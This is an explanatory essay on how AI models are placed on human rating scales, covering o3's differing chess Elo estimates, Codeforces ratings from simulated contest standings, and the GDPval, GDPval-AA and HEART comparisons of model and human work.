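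o3's rating of 1334 is in that gap. A player rated 1334 should score 99.5% against the random mover and 16% against Maia-1100, so neither opponent is well matched. o3 won 17 of its 27 games, lost 9 and drew 1. Its rating deviation is 130, which gives the published interval of 1079 to 1589. By the standard-error formula, about seven games against an equally rated opponent would give the same precision.

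GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the older language model, provides one rough check on the scale because it also has a rating on Lichess itself. It is rated 1755 on Lichess and 1643 on chessbenchllm, with an interval of 1545 to 1741 for the latter. The gap of about 110 points is much smaller than the differences between the estimates for o3.

### Converting Chess.com, Lichess and FIDE ratings

Chessiverse says Lichess ratings are 200 to 300 points higher than Chess.com ratings. Adding that difference to o3's 758 would give 958 to 1058 on the Lichess scale, closing between a third and a half of the gap to 1334.

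The adjustment between the two scales may still be too small at o3's level. Lichess starts new players at 1500, while the average Chess.com player is rated 611, which suggests that the scales differ much more near the bottom. A conversion based on strong players could therefore be badly wrong for o3.

For FIDE ratings, chessbenchllm uses survey data from the website ChessGoals. This is linking through people who have ratings on both scales, and it covers only Lichess Classical ratings from 1715 to 2500. Some pairs from the site's table show how the conversion changes over that range:

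| Lichess Classical | Estimated FIDE | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2357 | 2265 | 92 |
| 2243 | 2132 | 111 |
| 2037 | 1825 | 212 |
| 1816 | 1560 | 256 |
| 1740 | 1468 | 272 |

No fixed number of points converts Lichess ratings to FIDE ratings. Lichess ratings of 2037 and 2243 are 206 points apart, but the corresponding FIDE ratings are 307 points apart, which raises the stronger player's expected score from 77% to 85%.

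At 1334, o3 is outside the survey's range, and the site rightly gives it no FIDE estimate, because FIDE's list starts at 1400. Kaggle's 1686 is high enough for that list, but it comes from CCRL, whose ratings the survey doesn't cover. It therefore doesn't show that o3 is as strong as a club player with a FIDE rating of 1686.

The survey also links the ratings of people rather than programs. Even if it converts a person's Lichess rating accurately, it may not do so for a language model, whose strengths and weaknesses could matter more in one pool than in the other.

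### How much each difference could explain

Reasoning effort is the most likely reason for much of the spread. Kolasani and colleagues tested two smaller models related to o3 at several effort settings against Dragon's level 1. Going from low to medium effort raised o3-mini's score from 11% to 40%, equivalent to almost 300 Elo points, and o4-mini's from 30% to 54%, or about 170 points. A similar gain for o3 would account for most of the gap that remains between 758 and 1334 after the conversion from Chess.com to Lichess ratings.

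Effort can matter far more than that. On chessbenchllm, Google's Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high effort (51 games) and 623 at medium (34 games), while GPT-5.5 is rated between 378 and 523 at four settings from low to extra high, with no clear trend. In Kaggle's model-against-model ratings, Gemini 3 Pro is 316 points ahead of o3. On chessbenchllm, it is 629 points ahead at high effort and 711 behind at medium. Neither Kaggle nor chessbenchllm gives o3's effort setting, so their published figures can't show how much of the spread is due to effort.

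The interval around o3's rating extends about 65 points either way on LLM Chess and about 255 on chessbenchllm, so the difference between the two ratings is uncertain by about 263 points. After the conversion, the ratings still differ by 276 to 376 points, slightly more than chance would usually produce.

A weak model's rating can depend heavily on how a benchmark treats illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess competition came from illegal moves. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of choosing an illegal move on each attempt. With two attempts allowed, as on chessbenchllm, it forfeits on one move in 100 and loses about a third of its 40-move games this way. With Kaggle's four attempts, it forfeits on one move in 10,000 and loses fewer than one game in 200 this way.

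This also explains how 70 of chessbenchllm's 141 entries can be below the random mover. The random mover plays badly, but it never forfeits.

The effect is probably small for o3. On chessbenchllm, 99.2% of its moves were legal at the first attempt. If its second attempts were just as reliable, it would forfeit about one 40-move game in 400. They are likely to be less reliable, because a model that fails in a position once may fail there again. If its second attempts always failed, o3 would forfeit about a quarter of its games. Under Kaggle's rules, o3 and models of similar strength needed roughly 0.5 to 1.7 retries per game, so probably few of o3's games reached a fourth failure.

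LLM Chess let o3 request the legal moves, which should have helped it, so this option can't explain why LLM Chess has the lowest estimate. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the option, the scores of two models at low effort fell against the random mover, from 63% to 37% for Grok 3 Mini and from 95% to 87% for o4-mini. Both drops equal about 190 Elo points, though each score comes from only 30 games.

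Other parts of the set-up may have held o3 back. In LLM Chess, a model normally has to ask for the board and the legal moves before choosing a move. When Kolasani and colleagues put both in the prompt instead, o4-mini's score at low effort rose from 73% to 97%, a gain of about 400 points, while Grok 3 Mini gained only about 80. Adding the earlier moves raised Grok 3 Mini by about 110 points and o4-mini by about 30. None of these tests included o3, and thirty games against a random mover are too few to measure such effects precisely.

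These estimates can't be added together because they come from different models and some overlap. For example, more effort improves a model's moves but also makes a timeout more likely.

A few thousand games between Dragon's levels, Maia and the weakened versions of Stockfish would show how far apart the three sets of anchors are in games among programs. o3 could then play all of them with the same effort setting, prompt and rule for illegal moves. If its ratings on the three scales still differed after the engine games were used to convert between them, the cause would have to be o3's particular strengths and weaknesses against each engine.

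### The standings in November 2026

Kaggle's chess leaderboard has had several leaders since o3 won the opening tournament. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top in February. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon led 39 models with a rating of 1648, according to *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

That 1648 is a model-against-model rating with the weakest model set at 0, so it can't be compared with o3's estimated rating of 1686 on the human scale. It can't be compared with Gemini 3 Pro's earlier 1325 either, because the zero point moves when the weakest model changes. To keep ratings comparable across updates, Plomecka and colleagues can instead hold the average rating of a group of unchanged models constant.

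Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort was the top language model on chessbenchllm in mid-November, with a rating of 2243. It had played 13 games, winning 7, losing 5 and drawing 1. Its rating interval ran from 2038 to 2449, which includes the ratings of the next four language-model entries. The site converts 2243 to a FIDE rating of about 2132, but the lower end of the interval converts to about 1825.

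Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort was rated 2101 after a single game, which it lost. The site's stated starting rating is 1500 and a loss can't raise a rating, so the 2101 must depend on something besides that game. Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium effort (2037 from 60 games) and GPT-6 Astra at high effort (1996 from 61) were two of the better-tested models near the top, but their intervals still extended about 100 points either way.

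The site's author expects language models to do worse against people than these ratings suggest, because people are better at exploiting systematic weaknesses. DeepMind's chess network had a higher rating against people than against bots, but the difference may come from the separate rating pools. The prediction is plausible for opponents who can prepare. Someone who notices that a model repeatedly mishandles a certain kind of endgame can steer the next game towards it, whereas a Maia network doesn't adapt from one game to the next.

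## Codeforces ratings, where models are placed in human contest standings

Programming contests can place models on a human scale more directly than the chess projects, which used engines to place o3. Codeforces is a website where large numbers of rated people solve the same problems at the same time, and it publishes the standings. Researchers can give a model those problems afterwards, work out where it would have finished, and calculate its rating from the ratings of the people in the contest. The result is human-calibrated because it is based on the measured results of identified contestants. However, it also depends on how fast the researchers assume the model worked and how many attempts they gave it, and these choices can change the rating by hundreds of points.

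### How contestants earn their ratings

A contest usually lasts a few hours. A program counts only if it passes all of a problem's tests. The points for a problem fall as time passes, and each wrong submission before the right one lowers them further, so two people who solve the same problems can finish far apart in the standings.

Mike Mirzayanov, who founded the site, explains in *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015) how it extends Elo's formula to many players. For any two contestants, the formula gives the chance that one will finish above the other. Contestant $i$'s expected place is 1 plus the sum of every rival's chance of finishing higher:

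$$\text{expected place}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_i - r_j)/400}}$$

Before one contest in 2015, the contestant known as tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Another contestant, Petr, had a rating of 3029 and an expected place of about 10.7.

Codeforces updates a contestant's rating by comparing their actual place with their expected place. If a contestant rated 2300 faces 1,000 people all rated 1900, each of them has a 1-in-11 chance of finishing higher, so the contestant's expected place is about 92nd. If the contestant comes 23rd, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the two places, √(92 × 23) = 46, and finds the rating for which 46th would be the expected place, which is 2431. It then moves the contestant's rating halfway there, to about 2365. A small correction to everyone's rating change stops ratings from inflating.

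A contestant rated 2559 would be expected to place 23rd, so this contestant's rating has moved only a quarter of the way from 2300 to 2559. This agrees with the estimate in *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System* (rng_58, 2017) that the latest contest makes up about 25% of a person's new rating.

### From a place in the standings to a model's rating

A model has no earlier rating, so researchers calculate one from its place alone. If it finishes in place $m$ among people with ratings $r_j$, its rating $r$ is the solution of

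$$m = 1 + \sum_{j} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - r_j)/400}}$$

The right-hand side falls as $r$ rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly narrowing the range. In the example above, a model in 23rd place would immediately get a rating of 2559, while the person with the same result has 2365. *Solvita* (2026), which rates a programming agent in a similar way, calls its figure a contest-local estimate to distinguish it from an official account rating.

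An estimate from a single contest can be unusually high or low, so researchers combine results from several contests. Human contestants, unlike models in simulated contests, have also had some control over which contests affect their ratings. Users commenting on Mirzayanov's first description of the system complained that contestants could keep their ratings unchanged by looking at the problems and leaving without submitting anything.

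Moving up one place raises the rating far more near the top of the standings than lower down. In the same example, moving from 11th place to 10th raises it by 19 points, from 2698 to 2717, while moving from third to second raises it by 121, from 2979 to 3100. Neither first nor last place gives a finite rating. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the 1 in the formula, which gives the winner a finite rating of 3100 in this example. This change to the formula makes a trivial difference in the middle of the standings but a large one at the top.

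### Time, penalties and number of attempts

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI simulated 12 Codeforces contests from December 2023 to August 2024. All were open to Division 1, the site's strongest group of contestants, and took place after the models' training cut-off. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem, ran the complete tests, and counted a problem as solved if any submission passed.

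To account for solving time, OpenAI gave the model the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. This rule limits the model's advantage from working on every problem at once. OpenAI says o3's rating would have been higher if it had been scored on its real thinking time, given enough hardware. OpenAI then found the rating that made the model's contest places most probable, and checked that the same method recovered people's known ratings.

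The median rule puts strong models at a disadvantage on easy problems. Many contestants solve these, so the median time is that of someone rated well below 2700. A strong model is therefore given a slower time than people of its own level, and has to make up the points on harder problems.

CodeElo, a benchmark from 2025, also calculates ratings from places in the standings, but it submits the model's programs to Codeforces itself, so the tests are certain to match those used for people. Zheng, Dong and colleagues object that limits on automated access make large evaluations of this kind hard to reproduce. Official judging also can't establish when a model would have submitted a program in a contest that is already over, so anyone who calculates a place in the standings has to assume a submission time or ignore time, and decide which failed attempts incur penalties.

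*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's rating from the individual problems it solves or fails, without using contest standings. After a contest, Codeforces gives each problem a rating, defined so that a contestant with the same rating had a 50% chance of solving it. The paper treats each problem as an opponent with that rating and uses Elo's formula to find the model rating that best fits the results. An initial assumption about which ratings are plausible keeps the estimate finite even if the model solves nothing. In the main comparison, each model has one attempt per problem, with no time penalty.

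LiveCodeBench Pro says that other reports give models 200 to 300 extra points by assuming unlimited typing speed, and that its own method removes the effect of speed. But human speed still affects the problem ratings. People fail some problems because they run out of time, which raises those problems' ratings, and a model with no time limit then gets extra credit for solving them. For example, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) notes in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that the same problem can have a higher rating in a combined contest than in a Division 1 contest, because contestants have more problems to finish before they reach it.

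The rating of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, depended heavily on the test method. OpenAI reported 2719, with multiple attempts and access to a terminal where the model could run its code. The LiveCodeBench Pro team estimated 2116 at high effort, with one attempt and no terminal. At medium effort, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the rating from 1793 to 2334. The team attributes the remaining gap of about 400 points between 2334 and OpenAI's figure to the terminal. Some of that gap could be due to effort, because with one attempt the model rated 323 points higher at high effort than at medium.

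A single rating also hides large differences between topics. On problems that involve segment trees, an advanced way of organising data, o4-mini-high was rated 2495. On interactive problems, where a program exchanges messages with the judge, it was rated about 1500. People's ratings varied less from topic to topic, so a person and a model with the same overall rating may solve quite different problems. (OpenAI left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade.)

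### What OpenAI's ratings and percentiles show

Newer models have overtaken the systems in OpenAI's paper, but its results show how much a rating can depend on the way a system chooses which programs to submit.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, after discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
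| o1-ioi, with its full selection method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Its selection method takes a large number of candidate programs, groups those that give the same outputs on test inputs written by the model, scores each group, and submits programs from the best groups. This selection added 407 points to its Codeforces rating without any change to the model. Discarding programs that failed the public tests accounted for 285 of those points.

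At the IOI, o1-ioi competed under the same conditions as the students, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. If its 50 submissions per problem had been chosen at random, it would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

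A system at the 98th percentile on Codeforces was about average at the IOI. Anyone can join Codeforces, whereas each country sends only its best four students to the IOI. The two results are consistent if a typical IOI contestant would be in the top few percent on Codeforces. The IOI also scores problems differently, including by giving partial credit, so the difference in contestants may not fully explain the gap.

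Nearly identical Codeforces ratings can be reported as very different percentiles. OpenAI put GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile. LiveCodeBench Pro rated a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 804 and placed it in the top 70.7% of human contestants, or about the 29th percentile. OpenAI compared its model with the site's active participants, while LiveCodeBench Pro describes its comparison group as all human contestants. A percentile should therefore come with a more precise description of the comparison group than "Codeforces users".

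### Does a 2700 rating mean solving 2700-rated problems?

OpenAI had published few details of its method when it announced o3 in December 2024 with a rating of 2727. raoxj suspected that a model could reach this rating by solving much easier problems very fast. People usually solve problems at their own level late in a contest, when each is worth less than 60% of its original points. A model that solved easier problems immediately could collect nearly all the points for them.

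To test the idea, raoxj calculated the score a model would need for a performance of about 2727 in eight recent contests. raoxj assumed that the model solved problems in order of difficulty, each within the first minute and at the first attempt. In the three contests restricted to Division 1, it would have to always solve the problems rated up to 1700 and solve the next problem, rated between 2100 and 2400, about 69% to 83% of the time. Adding one wrong submission per problem raised these percentages but didn't change which problems the model needed to solve. In contests open to everyone, the hardest problem it needed was typically rated between 2200 and 2500.

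The arithmetic supports the objection for any method that gives models near-instant times. But OpenAI's method gave o3 median human scores. OpenAI's paper lists o3's result on every problem, and the totals are as follows.

| Problem rating | Number of problems | Solved by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2300 | 48 | 45 |
| 2300 to 2600 | 19 | 17 |
| 2700 to 2900 | 11 | 8 |
| 3000 and above | 24 | 3 |

By the Elo formula, a person rated 2724 should solve about 4 of the 11 problems rated 2700 to 2900, but o3 solved 8. This is expected under the median rule, which gave o3 slow times on easy problems, so it had to solve more hard ones to reach the same rating. It solved 73 of all 102 problems, or 72%, while the best human contestants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

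The best reply to raoxj is therefore that o3 did solve problems at this level, but with considerable help from sampling. o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function chose which ones to submit. If OpenAI had submitted one random program per problem, o3 would have solved about 3 of the 11 problems on average, and with ten random programs per problem, about 6. On one problem rated 2300, only 6 of the programs were correct, and the scoring function ranked one of them first. The rating of 2724 measures o3 together with this selection process, and a single answer from o3 would be much less reliable.

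### How far the set-up can move a rating

DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2029 for DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025. A later report gave a rating of 1530 for the same version, 499 points lower. The LiveCodeBench Pro team estimated 1442.

This discrepancy led Zheng, Dong and colleagues to test how much a rating depends on the order of submissions, the choice of contests, and the run of the model. They collected 37 contests from February to September 2025, with 260 problems and 13,691 test cases. They ran the comparisons on eight of these contests, two from each of the site's four divisions, with five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini.

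#### Submission order

Researchers often generate several programs for a problem and then choose the order in which to submit them. The model loses points for each failed program submitted before a correct one. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compared submitting a correct program first with submitting it after all the failures, and found a difference of up to 394 points, for Qwen3 in one Division 2 contest.

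The typical effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek V3.1, the difference averaged 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 points with nine. A random order would usually fall between the extremes, so submission order is unlikely to explain most of a 500-point gap.

#### Contest division

Codeforces Division 4 contests are for people rated up to 1400, Division 3 for those up to 1600, Division 2 usually for those up to 1900, and Division 1 for those rated 1900 or above. DeepSeek V3.1 was rated 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. In its two Division 1 contests, it was rated 1098 and 909.

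Such inconsistent ratings suggest that some of the contests were a poor match for the models. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and the two resulting ratings differed by 1,348 points. When even the weakest contestants are strong, a single problem can decide whether a model finishes near the bottom or well above it. Such a contest, like o3's most lopsided games against Dragon, provides little information about a player's exact strength.

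Easy contests may fail to distinguish between models that harder contests separate. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 were rated 2054 and 2388.5 in Division 1, but both got exactly 1500.5 in Division 4.

A method based on problem ratings reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Using this method, LiveCodeBench Pro gave o4-mini-high ratings from 1840 to 2235 across six types of contest. Ten models averaged 1422 in Division 4 but 1111 in contests open to everyone. Models got higher ratings in easy contests by this method, but MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 got higher ratings in Division 1 when ratings were based on their places in the standings, so no fixed adjustment for division would work for both methods.

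#### Repeated runs

Zheng, Dong and colleagues also ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, a range of 349 points. The range was 215 points for DeepSeek V3.1 and 29 for Kimi K2.

These are averages over eight contests, so the instability in a single contest can be greater. More contests and more runs would reduce the instability, but averaging can't correct for a biased choice of contests.

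#### Limits of the experiment

With only two contests per division, a difference between divisions could partly reflect which contests were chosen. The experiments on divisions and repeated runs also put failed programs first, which lowers the ratings. A language model generated most of the test inputs, and the expected outputs came from official solutions. If these tests missed errors that Codeforces would have caught, the ratings would be too high.

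The figures of 394, 1,122 and 349 points are also the largest that Zheng, Dong and colleagues found, so they are not estimates of the error in a typical published rating. But they show that an unexplained difference of a few hundred points between two reports is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Ratings reported in 2026

In *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (February 2026), Google announced a Codeforces rating of 3455 for the reasoning mode of that name. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the test used 222 problems from contests between April and October 2025, with one attempt each. It included only problems rated above 1500 by clist.by, a website separate from Codeforces. Google doesn't explain how it converted the results into a rating. If it used problem difficulty, as LiveCodeBench Pro does, leaving out easy problems should make little difference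 to such a strong model's rating. If it used places in the standings, it must have made assumptions about the missing problems and about time.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a much fuller account. DeepSeek used 14 Division 1 contests from May to November 2025, with 114 problems in total. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and DeepSeek considered random selections of ten in random order. It applied OpenAI's median rule for time and failed attempts, then converted the total score into a place and a rating. It averaged the rating over the possible selections and then over the contests. This handles submission order better than using a single sequence. Experts wrote the tests, so a program might pass them and still fail on Codeforces.

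| System | Rating | Evaluated by | Contests or problems | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early version | 2724 | OpenAI | 12 contests, 2023–24 | Ten, chosen from 1,162 programs | Median human score |
| o4-mini-high | 2116 | LiveCodeBench Pro team | Rated problems | One | Not counted |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | Google | 222 problems, 2025 | One | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3206 | DeepSeek | 14 contests, 2025 | Ten, random from 32 programs | Median human score |

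In the same evaluation, DeepSeek rated GPT-5.4 at 3168 and both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3052. These ratings are more comparable with each other than with Google's 3455, because DeepSeek used one method for all of them. However, the ratings for V4-Pro and V4-Flash are for "Max" effort, and at "High" effort V4-Pro's rating was 287 points lower, at 2919. DeepSeek says 3206 would put V4-Pro 23rd among people on the Codeforces leaderboard.

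By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had reported a rating of 3471 for a newer model. It also listed V4-Pro at 3348 and V4-Flash at 3289, which are 142 and 237 points above their earlier ratings. Different contests, a different procedure or updated models could explain the increases. The newer model leads V4-Pro by 123 points if both ratings come from the later report, but by 265 if V4-Pro's rating comes from the earlier one.

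At this level, a difference of 142 points may represent only about two places. Interpolating between the ratings of tourist and Petr in Mirzayanov's 2015 example gives expected places of about 4.6 for a rating of 3206 and 2.7 for 3348. Today's contests have different participants, but small changes in a model's place near the top will still have large effects on its rating.

The strongest models are also nearing the top of what the scale can measure. The hardest problems in OpenAI's set were rated 3500, so a method based on problem difficulty has few problems left that could separate these models. A method based on standings reaches a similar limit once a model comes first in every contest.

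### Has contestants' use of AI changed the scale?

Ratings from different years are comparable only if the human rating scale stays the same. People can now cheat in online contests by using AI, and if many do, their ratings may partly measure the AI they use.

The best available evidence is indirect and comes from LiveCodeBench Pro, which tracked three models over successive contests and found that their ratings fell sharply in the most recent ones. o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points, ending at about 1400. As with the Maia bots on Lichess, changes in a fixed model's rating can reflect changes in the contests or in the people it is compared with.

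The team suggests that problem-setters may have begun to choose tasks that are hard for models, so that contestants gain less from using AI. It also mentions ordinary changes in the style of problems. Contestants' own use of AI could also lower a model's estimated rating, even if neither the model nor the type of problem had changed. If many contestants use a model to solve a problem that would otherwise be hard for them, Codeforces gives that problem a lower rating because more people solved it, and models then get less credit for solving it. Problems that models can't solve keep their high ratings.

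No one has tested these explanations against each other, and a drop over a few contests could be partly chance, so the evidence does not establish that AI use has changed people's ratings.

The average human rating wouldn't settle the question either, because Codeforces adjusts the rating changes after each contest to add up to roughly zero or slightly less. If some contestants gain points by using AI, others lose them, and the average hardly moves. A better test would be to follow people who also compete in supervised, in-person contests. If some of them started doing much better online while their supervised results stayed the same, AI use would be a likely reason.

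Researchers could also run o3 on DeepSeek's 14 contests from 2025, with the same selection process as before. If its rating were well below 2724, part of the apparent gap between o3 and newer models would depend on which years' contests the researchers used.

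## Human work compared with models' work in GDPval and HEART

Codeforces can rank a model among people because its tests decide which programs are correct. No test can decide which of two sales forecasts, or which of two replies to someone in distress, is better, so that work needs judges. In two recent evaluations, judges compared models' work directly with people's, on professional tasks in GDPval and on emotional support in HEART.

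### Professionals and models in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations in which people work mostly on computers. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. Each supplied a request, any files needed to carry it out, and a finished piece of work.

OpenAI hired other experts from the same occupation to grade the work on 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. The graders read the request and ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

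In these first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The paper's cost analysis lists win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them.

The 47.6% can't be converted directly into an Elo gap, because it counts a tie as a full win, while Elo counts it as half a win. If there were no ties, Claude would be 17 Elo points below the professionals. If ties made up 10 of the 47.6 percentage points, Claude's expected score would be 42.6%, which would put it 52 points below them.

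The sampling error is also larger than it would be for 1,980 independent comparisons, because the nine comparisons on each task all involve the same piece of human work. The 47.6% would be uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way if all the comparisons were independent, and by nearly 7 points if each task counted only once. A model's win rate in a single occupation is based on comparisons with just five pieces of human work.

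#### How far the graders agreed

Two human graders who looked at the same attempt agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues count half an agreement when one grader calls a tie and the other a win or a loss, so graders who chose at random would reach about 50%. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time.

Other experts then reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, they preferred GPT-5's work. In about 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% where they judged it catastrophic. Their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A win rate counts all these losses equally, although a client could use a slightly weaker report and might be harmed by a catastrophic one.

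#### One piece of human work per task

The professional who wrote the task also produced the human entry. That person knew the job behind the request and may have understood what was wanted better than someone who only read the instructions. Reviewers checked that another professional could do the task from the materials supplied, but that doesn't show how well another professional would have done it.

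Interpreting a score near 50% requires knowing how often a second professional, given the same instructions, would beat the original work. If that rate is 40%, a model that scores 47% does better than the second professionals would, but if it is 50%, the model does slightly worse. Having another professional attempt each of the 220 tasks would measure this rate. It would cost about $79,000 before grading, at the average of $361 per task that Patwardhan and colleagues estimate from median wages.

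Other features of GDPval probably favour the models. The requests specify what the work should contain, whereas professionals often have to work that out. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. Models also did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell as tasks got longer.

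### GDPval-AA: the same tasks without the professional

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own version of the 220 tasks, called GDPval-AA, and uses AI judges to compare models with each other. In one task, the model acts as a touring band's sound technician and must draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, v2.1. Each model has a command line, web access and up to 250 turns. One of three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then compares two models' submissions without knowing which model made which. The anchor is a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum effort, whose rating is fixed at 1600.

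In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, at 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating is uncertain by about 26 points either way, so the three are practically tied.

Even a comparison between two models on this list needs care, because v2.1 uses a variant of the Bradley–Terry model called Crowd-BT. It assumes that judges sometimes pick the wrong submission. In its usual form,

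$$P(\text{judge prefers } A) = \eta\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is A's chance of winning according to the Elo formula, and $\eta$ is the judge's reliability, which ranges from 0.5 for a judge who guesses to 1 for a perfect judge. Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points over the anchor gives $p$ = 82%. A judge with $\eta$ = 0.9 would prefer its work only 76% of the time.

#### Why a higher score doesn't mean beating a professional

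The comparisons for v2.1 include no professional's work, so the ratings measure the models only against one another. Claude Opus 5.5 would have an expected score of 96% against professionals' work if that work belonged at 1300 on this scale, and 21% if it belonged at 2100. The comparisons behind the leaderboard are equally consistent with both possibilities.

A model could also gain points without improving relative to professionals. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A model with better layout than other models might gain points and still lose to professionals on accuracy. Mistakes that every model makes don't affect the ratings, but a professional who avoided them might beat every model.

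#### The human baseline of June 2026

An earlier version, GDPval-AA v2, did have a human reference point. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced it in June 2026, with human performance set at 1000. Claude Fable 5 led with 1818, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 1638 and GPT-5.5 with 1531. The company did not explain in the announcement how it had measured the human level. A wiki article, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, describes it as the level of the human experts' work.

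If that is right, Claude Fable 5's 818-point lead gives it an expected score of 99% against a professional. But much of that lead may be extrapolated. In v2.1, once Artificial Analysis has rough ratings for models, it mostly pairs those with similar ratings. If it did the same in June, it would rarely have compared the leading model directly with professionals, and the model's lead would depend on a chain of comparisons, as chess engines' 3700 ratings do.

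Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced this baseline when it re-anchored the scale in September to make ratings more stable as new models joined. Version 2.1 then introduced the DeepSeek anchor and Crowd-BT. Even if the company chose 1600 to keep the numbers close to earlier ones, professionals may no longer be at 1000, because Crowd-BT also changes the distances between ratings.

#### Two models that link the evaluations

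GPT-4o and GPT-5 were tested in both GDPval and GDPval-AA, so their results can be used to link the two. The ratings below are on the original GDPval-AA scale, as systems-analysis.ru copied them in July 2026. The calculation treats the GDPval win rates as expected scores.

| Model | GDPval-AA rating | Win rate against professionals in GDPval | Gap in Elo points | Rating this implies for professionals |
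|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 348 | 12.5% | 338 | 686 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1294 | 39.0% | 78 | 1372 |

The two estimates are nearly 700 points apart. Part of the difference may be because the models had different tools in the two evaluations, and because the GPT-5 attempts in the cost analysis may not have used high effort. At medium effort, GPT-5's GDPval-AA rating was 1000, which would put professionals at 1078, still almost 400 points above the estimate from GPT-4o.

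The judges are another likely cause. Kargi and Salinas found that AI judges exaggerate the distance between strong and weak models. Human graders who often disagree shrink it, because even poor work then wins some comparisons. Because of these two effects, adding a fixed number of points can't convert one set of results into the other.

The June baseline falls between the two estimates. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were rated 1890 and 1769 on the original scale, each about 245 points higher than on the June scale, so a professional rated 1000 in June would have been at about 1245 on the original scale. All these estimates are far below 1890, which suggests that AI judges would prefer the work of the best mid-2026 models to a professional's on these tasks. That conclusion depends on the human comparisons from GDPval or the June baseline, and it doesn't show whether human experts would agree.

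### HEART: people and models on one scale

*HEART* (2026) rates messages written by people alongside those written by models. Researchers at the company Hippocratic AI and three universities took 280 moments from an existing collection of text chats in which crowd workers supported each other through problems such as grief or job loss. They added 20 chats in which the person seeking help was hostile. Sixteen models and a group of people then wrote the supporter's next message.

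The group consisted of 12 people, a mix of crowd workers and clinicians. Three of them replied in each chat, which gave 900 human replies. The researchers asked for one to three sentences and banned the use of AI. Fifteen other people then judged pairs of anonymous replies, with five judgments per pair and 42,000 comparisons in total. (The paper is inconsistent on some details. One caption gives eight judges, and the judging rules forbid ties although the results include them.)

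The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons and centred the ratings on 1500. There were 18 entries in all.

| Rank | Entry | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 | 1611.8 |
| 2 | Polaris 4.0, Hippocratic AI's own model | 1604.0 |
| 3 | o3 | 1587.5 |
| 8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1531.8 |
| 9 | "Best Human" | 1510.0 |
| 10 | Claude 4 Opus | 1504.0 |
| 17 | Llama 3.1 70B | 1384.6 |
| 18 | Original replies from the chats | 1343.1 |

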